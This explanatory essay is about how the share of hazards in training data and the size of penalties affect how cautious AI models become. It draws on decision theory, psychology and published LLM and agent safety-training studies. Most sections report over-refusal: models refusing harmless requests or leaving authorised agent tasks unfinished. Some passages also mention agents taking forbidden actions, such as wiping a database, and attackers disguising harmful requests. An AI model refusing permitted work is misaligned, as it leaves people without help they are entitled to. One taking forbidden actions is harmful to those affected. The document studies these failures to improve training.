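Importance weights depend on how often hazards occur in deployment, and that rate may not be stable if users differ or attackers cause hazards on purpose. On this view, correcting to a single true rate gives false precision, and it is safer to leave hazards oversampled.

The minimax rule makes this idea precise by comparing policies at the frequencies where each performs worst and selecting the one whose worst performance is best. If the hazard can have any frequency, the minimax policy in the file-deletion example is never to delete, because deleting loses L per request when every request is a hazard. In ordinary use with L = 99, never deleting gives up the whole gain of 0.90 per request.

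A more useful version limits the frequencies to a plausible range. With two scenarios and a harm that only deletion can cause, the worst case is the top of that range, so the designer can train as though hazards were that common. If the odds lie between 1 to 3,000 and 1 to 300, the agent should behave as if they were 1 to 300, which is a k of about 3.3 relative to the usual estimate of 1 to 1,000. A k of 50 would guard against hazards with odds of 1 to 20, and designers who justify it by uncertainty should be willing to say that such odds are plausible.

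Protection can have a large downside. In the earlier example, 39,000 unclear but harmless requests come with 39 only copies. Let L = 100, and suppose hazards might be 20 times as common as they are in the logs.

| Policy for unclear requests | Reward at the logged rate | Reward if hazards are 20 times as common |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 35,100 | −39,000 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

Under the minimax rule, the designer holds back. A designer who goes by the average outcome should do so only if the higher rate is at least 47 per cent likely. If it is only 10 per cent likely, holding back loses far more on average than it saves. Minimax doesn't use these probabilities, so it suits a designer who has no idea what they are, but it wastes information if the designer has some idea.

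Chow and colleagues proved that this kind of protection and risk aversion can be equivalent. For a task with many steps, CVaR equals the expected cost under the worst allowed errors in the assumed probabilities. The errors at each step multiply, and their product over the whole episode can't exceed 1/α. With α = 5%, the limit is 20, so an adversary could double the probability of each of four successive mishaps (a factor of 16) but not five (a factor of 32). This is less pessimistic than assuming that the worst can happen at every step.

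The protection can also be partial. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) considers an adversary who can move the probabilities only part of the way, and shows that the worst case is then a blend:

(1 − ε) × ordinary average + ε × CVaR,

where ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1 and α = 5%, hazards can become at most 0.9 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 times as common. The always-delete agent scores about 0.71 on this measure, so it should go on deleting.

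This formula can also account for attackers if ε is the share of requests they control. In the extreme case, all of those requests are hazards. Even then, with L = 99, always deleting beats always holding back unless attackers send more than about 0.9 per cent of the requests. Attackers can't change how many ordinary users want their old screenshots deleted. They may also learn to make hazards look safe, and no sampling rate corrects for that.

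Uncertainty about frequencies is therefore a reason to choose a range, an ε or an α, and calculate the weights from it. It supports leaving enrichment uncorrected only if the training mix happens to match those weights. An agent that can tell what kind of machine it is working on may not need a single rate for all machines.

### The same dispute about human judgement

Psychologists have had a similar argument about whether people benefit from exaggerating danger. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) defends error management theory, which holds that evolution favours a bias towards the less harmful error. It gives the example of an animal that sees something that could be a snake or a stick. Sticks are nine times as common, jumping away from a stick costs 1, and failing to notice a snake costs up to 50. At 50, the animal should jump even when what it sees is five times as typical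 of a stick as of a snake. Smoke detectors that go off when someone burns toast follow the same principle.

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, accept that the animal should jump but deny that it needs a false belief to do so. It can judge the chance of a snake correctly and still jump at low odds. They object that Haselton and Nettle blur this distinction by defining a belief as behaving or reasoning as if something were true. People tend to think an approaching sound will arrive sooner than it does. Preparing early is sensible, but McKay and Efferson point out that it would be better to estimate the arrival time accurately and then choose to prepare early.

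Their model closely resembles the exchange between k and L. Raising the perceived cost of an error and raising the believed probability of danger both make the cautious choice more likely, and as with Drèze's sailor, an observer can't tell from behaviour alone which one changed. They conclude that a distorted belief can be useful only if something prevents an accurate one, such as the extra brain tissue needed to compute it. A training algorithm that discards the size of the penalty has a comparable constraint, but it is prevented from expressing the cost rather than from learning the frequency.

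*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) used a model and an experiment to separate choices from beliefs. When one kind of error was worse than the other, people made more of the milder errors to avoid the worse ones. In the model, beliefs often still evolved in the correct direction unless the built-in bias was strong.

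Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, offer a position between the two. They suggest that people judge an action by imagining a few of its possible outcomes. If people imagined outcomes at their true rates, they would need almost 700,000 attempts for an even chance of thinking of a one-in-a-million disaster. Under their proposal, utility-weighted sampling, people imagine each outcome with a probability proportional to

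its true probability × how far its value is from the usual one.

They then give the extreme outcomes less weight to compensate. If the disaster is a billion times as bad as an ordinary outcome, it comes to mind first more than 99.8 per cent of the time.

This is corrected enrichment, but the correction works poorly in tiny samples. The method divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights, so with a single imagined outcome the weight cancels. Someone considering Russian roulette would think of death and judge the game about six times as bad as it is on average, because only one game in six ends in death. They would still make the right choice. Lieder and colleagues accept this bias in exchange for much less noise, and it shrinks as the number of samples grows. A training run with hundreds of staged hazards needs this compromise much less than a person with a few seconds to decide.

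The theory predicts that people will overestimate the frequency of extreme events. In an experiment, 78 people estimated how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in a year. The more extreme an event seemed, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 159. *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior* also reports that people drew rare outcomes too often when they chose what to sample, which biased the average they experienced.

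By contrast, in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people who learned from experience chose as though rare events were rarer than they were. Making the rare event extreme reduced this effect but did not remove it. The paper suggests that people may rely on small samples, which can miss the rare event completely. A short training run that samples hazards at their natural rate can miss them in the same way.

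## What do safety training runs for language models show?

Language models trained on a larger share of harmful requests refuse more often, including some harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. The theory predicts this if the hazard is a request with a harmful purpose, acting means answering it, and holding back means refusing or steering the conversation elsewhere. But the published runs also suggest that the overall share of harmful requests matters less than whether the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones.

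### Beam's five harmful tasks for every harmless one

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the safety training of Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. Reflection trained one copy of the model on coding and other skills and another on safety, then merged them. The safety copy first learned to imitate written examples, 1.6 per cent of which concerned safety. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which safety tasks made up a fixed 5 per cent of the mix. Harmful safety tasks outnumbered harmless ones five to one.

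An automated judge passed responses that answered a harmless request or that refused or redirected a harmful one, and failed all others. Reflection mentions no severity weights, so helping with a prank and helping with a weapon would presumably count as equal failures.

If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, the model loses as much by refusing a harmless request as by answering a harmful one, so only the mix of training requests makes harm count for more. Suppose some requests look alike to the model, and one in six of them would be harmful in a balanced mix. Sampling harmful requests five times as often as harmless ones changes the odds of harm from 1:5 to 1:1, so the model does equally well by answering or refusing. A balanced mix with a penalty of 5 for answering a harmful request would set the same threshold for refusing.

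The enrichment relative to real use is probably much larger, though Reflection doesn't report how often harmful requests occur in deployment. If one in 100 sensitive-sounding requests from real users were harmful, k would be 5 × 99 = 495, and the model would learn to refuse such requests once the risk of harm reached about 0.2 per cent.

Safety tasks are 5 per cent of the training mix, and 83 per cent of them are harmful, so harmful tasks make up only about 4 per cent of the whole mix. Which figure matters depends on how well the model can distinguish safety tasks from other requests. A request to fix a sorting function looks nothing like a safety task, so the five-to-one odds of harm among safety tasks should hardly affect the model's response. A question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller does look like a safety task, whether a worried parent or a poisoner asks it, so those odds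 are more likely to affect the response.

The figures in the next table are calculated backwards from Beam's final scores, using the relative change that Reflection reports for each stage. The calculation assumes that each change is measured from the previous stage.

| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | about 86% | about 83% |
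| After reinforcement learning | about 93% | about 74% |
| After merging | 88.9% | 81.5% |

In relative terms, reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3 per cent and lowered answers to harmless ones by 10.5 per cent. Merging then lowered the refusals by 4.4 per cent and raised the answers by 9.9 per cent. Reflection reports the same back-and-forth across its training iterations.

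The middle row is what a five-to-one mix without importance weights should produce. But Reflection reports no run with a different ratio, and other features of the training could have had the same effect. The training left out tasks that the model already handled reliably, so the remaining ones were unusually hard. Every multi-turn task also contained at least one harmful turn, so the model could have learned to treat a long conversation as a warning sign, which would cause over-refusal at any ratio.

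The recovery during merging also has more than one possible explanation, and Reflection doesn't isolate the cause. In this step the merged model produces its own responses and learns from both copies. The copy trained on skills had presumably seen few tasks where refusing was the better choice, so merging may have diluted the hazards much as a lower enrichment factor would.

### The same data in a larger model

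In an early version of this training, Reflection increased the safety copy from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or method. Over-refusal fell by 48.7 per cent in relative terms. The share of harmful requests that the model refused or redirected fell by 3.1 per cent.

This is consistent with the condition that enrichment changes the best policy only when requests are ambiguous or the model lacks the capacity to separate them. A small model may have to treat all questions about poisons alike, and if many of those in its training mix come from poisoners, its best policy is to refuse them all. A larger model can learn which details distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones. The mix should still determine how cautious it is when a locksmith and a burglar type the same question.

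However, better separation alone wouldn't make the model answer more harmful requests. If the smaller model had refused 20 per cent of harmless requests and 90 per cent of harmful ones, the larger model would have refused about 10 and 87 per cent. Some of the drop in refusals could come from the larger model being less cautious. Reflection doesn't report how often each model refuses harmless requests when both refuse harmful ones at the same rate, which would show how much.

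The result could have other causes. The larger model may have started with different habits, or the same training may have changed it less. The result also comes from a single comparison on a preliminary version of the test. It is encouraging evidence that capacity removes some ambiguity, but it doesn't measure how much.

### Changing the share of harmful prompts

For Llama 2, released in 2023, Touvron and colleagues at Meta held the number of helpfulness examples at about 900,000 and added safety examples in steps, up to about 100,000. The model became safer and its average helpfulness held steady, but it refused more borderline harmless prompts. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, also from 2023, Bianchi and colleagues found that a few hundred safety examples, about 3 per cent of the training set, made a model much safer, but with too many it began to refuse harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

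Neither study varied a penalty alongside the mix. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) varied the share of harmful prompts in reinforcement learning from 10 to 90 per cent, which multiplies the odds of a harmful prompt by 81. It used TARS, a method that trains a model to reason before it answers. Models trained on more harmful prompts resisted attacks better but refused more harmless requests, so in these runs raising the share made the models more cautious.

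A higher share of harmful prompts also shortened the models' reasoning. If most prompts are harmful, a model can score well by refusing with little reasoning. Autor and colleagues found something similar with chest X-rays, where weighting one error heavily reduced the benefit of telling patients apart. Changing the share moved models along a trade-off between safety and refusals, but at every share, reinforcement learning with reasoning gave a better trade-off than the alternatives.

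Very small numbers of adversarial training examples can matter too. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of harmless instructions plus 50 to 100 adversarial prompts. Increasing the number of randomly chosen adversarial prompts from 50 to 100 raised explicit refusals from 125 to 461 on a test of 2,000 adversarial queries. Choosing 100 prompts for their differences in the model's internal representations raised refusals only slightly further, to 498. The test included only adversarial queries, so it doesn't measure how many harmless requests the extra caution led the model to refuse.

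### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

The overall share can be a poor guide to over-refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained to refuse harmful requests also learns to refuse in response to the harmless wording in them. One of their examples is a request for how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. A model trained to refuse this request may also refuse to explain how to retrieve documents from a cabinet legally.

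Their remedy is to rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one, keeping as much of the wording as possible, and to train the model to answer the harmless version. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 generic instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, using the same harmful examples in both cases. The table shows results for a version of Llama 3 with its refusals already removed, after it was trained to imitate the examples.

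| Test | Before safety training | With generic harmless data | With matched harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| General chat requests refused | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless but alarming requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Each matched example comes from a harmful one, so the two sets are presumably about the same size. If so, harmful requests made up about 1 per cent of the generic mix and 50 per cent of the matched mix. The matched mix produced far less over-refusal, despite its much higher share of harmful requests.

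The ambiguity condition explains how this can happen. Generic instructions contain hardly any questions about filing cabinets, so almost every training example on that topic calls for a refusal. The matched mix contains about one harmless request for each harmful one. To estimate k, an engineer should therefore count hazards among requests the model can't easily distinguish, not across the entire dataset.

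This doesn't explain why a model would refuse 96 per cent of school maths problems, which look nothing like burglary. The generic run may have gone wrong in some broader way. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, maths refusals were zero with either dataset. Matched data still reduced refusals of harmless but alarming requests, from 98.5 to 57.1 per cent, but the model answered 25.3 per cent of the harmful SORRY-Bench requests instead of 8.2 per cent. (The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss unusual refusals and miscount apologies.)

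A further test by Xue and colleagues is cleaner because it changes only how closely the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones. When they rewrote the matched examples to drop one detail, refusals of general chat requests rose from 21 to 55 per cent, and looser rewrites raised them to 60 per cent. Answers to harmful requests fell from 8.0 per cent to 3.5 and 4.2 per cent, respectively. Close resemblance evidently accounts for most of the reduction in over-refusal, but it also leads the model to answer somewhat more harmful requests.

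Xue and colleagues also varied the weights on harmful and harmless examples. With no weight on harmless data, the Llama 3 model refused all the sanitised requests. When each harmless example counted four times as much as a harmful one, it still refused 71 per cent, compared with 4 per cent before safety training. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing importance weights. But a weight of zero removes the harmless data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the weight from the effect of having any harmless examples.

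### Changing the reward and keeping the mix

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. They kept the data the same and compared three rewards for harmful prompts:

- a reward for a safe final answer;
- the same reward plus a bonus for exploring harmful ideas in the reasoning, with the total applied to the whole response;
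- the same two rewards applied separately, the bonus to the reasoning and the safety reward to the answer.

The third version is SEAR, the paper's own method. It is based on the idea that a model can better judge whether a request is harmful if it thinks through what a harmful reading would involve. The three versions scored 0.892, 0.910 and 0.930 on a measure that combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless prompts that sound alarming.

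The measure is the square root of the average of the two squared rates. A model that refused everything would still score 0.71, so a gain of 0.04 is larger than it looks. But Kim and Kumar made each model by averaging the weights of four training runs, so the gain can't be compared with the variation between runs.

SEAR changes what the model rewards itself for thinking about and leaves the penalty for a harmful answer unchanged. It improves the trade-off by making fewer requests ambiguous, as extra capacity might. The effective mix may also differ from one to one, because Kim and Kumar skip updates from responses whose safety score carries no signal relative to the rest of the group. Harmful prompts that the model always handles safely therefore drop out of training, much as groups with no signal do under DAPO.

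The form of the reward also matters for agents. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSAIC, which trains an agent to plan, optionally write out a safety check, and then act or refuse. A language model compares four attempts at the same task in pairs, and each attempt earns one point for each win and half a point for each tie.

This reward does not include a penalty L. An attempt that wipes a company's database and one that reads a file it shouldn't both earn zero if they lose to the same three other attempts. The designers instead express the balance of costs in the judge's instructions, which tell it to prefer helpful completion in ambiguous cases and never to favour refusing a harmless task. The judge doesn't always follow these instructions. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a summary of research on sound therapy, and the refusal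 earns 2 points out of 3, behind an attempt that found and read the relevant file but ahead of two that answered from memory.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried a judge that rated each attempt on its own. The agent trained with this judge, on the same tasks and from the same starting model, refused 79 per cent of harmful tasks and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Pairwise comparison raised these rates to 87 and 15 per cent. Part of this change is a shift towards caution, though they present it as better safety. But the pairwise agent scored higher on the harmless tasks it attempted, 0.61 against 0.54.

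### From different starting points to similar caution

Agarwal and colleagues applied MOSAIC to three models, using the same tasks, reward and settings for each. The table shows how often each model refused the harmful tasks in the AgentHarm test and their harmless counterparts.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before → after | Harmless tasks refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% |
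| Qwen3-4B | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% |

The figures suggest that MOSAIC moves models toward a common level of caution, although Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it adapts to each model's weaknesses and doesn't impose a uniform level. Before training, the rates for harmful tasks spanned 20 points, and afterwards they spanned 2. The rates for harmless tasks also moved closer together. This is what one would expect if the combination of task mix and reward determines a level of caution toward which training moves both timid and reckless models. Three models are too few to be sure, and Agarwal and colleagues don't state what share of the training tasks is harmful, so readers can't calculate what that level should have been.

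A before-and-after comparison of one model is therefore weak evidence about whether a training mix favors caution. If Agarwal and colleagues had tested only Phi-4, the same training would have appeared to make agents bolder.

### Authorised work that looks dangerous

An agent often can't tell at the start of a task whether an action is permitted, because it finds the evidence only while working. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle this problem, using four versions of each task with the same tools and workflow: an ordinary one, one that looks risky but is authorised, one that looks routine but requires a forbidden action, and one that is openly harmful. In the file-deletion example, the risky-looking version might ask the agent to delete a folder named "backups" that the records show is a duplicate.

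They ran 17 systems on 1,000 such families. The table gives some of the results for the two difficult versions.

| System | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The two Qwen rows suggest that most of the unfinished work reflects caution rather than a lack of skill, since a variant altered to refuse less completes more than twice as many authorised tasks. By a rough calculation, if there are 1,000 risky-looking authorised tasks for every forbidden one, the standard model leaves 531 more authorised tasks unfinished than the altered one and prevents 0.31 more forbidden ones. That trade is worthwhile only if one forbidden action is at least as bad as about 1,700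 unfinished tasks. If there were only ten authorised tasks for every forbidden one, the threshold would be about 17 unfinished tasks.

These figures measure how the models behave after training, but they don't show what caused that behaviour. Yang and colleagues don't know what training mixes the developers used, and the same model can behave differently in different software without being retrained. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1 per cent of the risky-looking authorised tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 36.6 per cent in OpenClaw, which pushes the model to keep working until the task is done.

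Yang and colleagues found that larger models weren't reliably better at completing authorised work, which seems to contradict Reflection's result. But they compared models from different companies and used commercial models as a stand-in for large ones, while Reflection compared two model sizes trained on the same data. More capacity may well reduce over-refusal when the training stays the same, but differences in training between companies may outweigh that benefit.

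Yang and colleagues also trained a separate model to rewrite the agent's plan just before each action. Its training examples included sound plans to leave unchanged, dangerous plans to redirect, and overcautious plans to revise so that the agent resumed the task. Across ten systems, the model raised completion of risky-looking authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safe handling of forbidden tasks by 5.4 points. For GPT-5.5, completion of the authorised tasks doubled to 57.8 per cent and safety on the forbidden tasks stayed at 99.5 per cent, but safety across all four versions fell from 99.4 to 95.5 per cent.

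An untrained version of the same rewriting model raised GPT-5.5's completion to 46.7 per cent but cut its safety on forbidden tasks to 87.6 per cent. Training on both kinds of mistake therefore improved both results, which neither a larger penalty nor a higher share of hazards could be expected to do. The agent learned which details separate the cases, as it did from the matched examples.

### Separating the penalty from the mix

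None of these studies varies the size of the penalty and the share of hazards independently. Reflection used one ratio and one pass-or-fail rule, the TARS runs changed the share, and SEAR and MOSAIC changed the form of the reward. None describes reweighting harmful prompts to match how often real users send them. The studies therefore can't show whether using five times as many harmful prompts has the same effect as a penalty five times as large, or whether any model's over-refusal comes from counting the same harm twice.

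Four training runs from the same starting model could test the exchange directly:

| Harmful to harmless prompts | Penalty for a harmful answer | Weight on harmful prompts | Expected effective penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 to 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 to 1 | 1 | 1/5 | 1 |

Here a wrong refusal carries a penalty of 1, and correct responses and refusals of harmful requests carry none. If oversampling and a larger penalty are interchangeable, the second and third models should refuse ambiguous requests equally often, and more often than the other two. All four should behave alike on requests they can recognise. Under GRPO with two outcomes per group, however, the third model should behave like the first, because normalising cancels the larger penalty. Training the four models with and without that normalisation would therefore also show whether a developer's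 written penalties have any effect.
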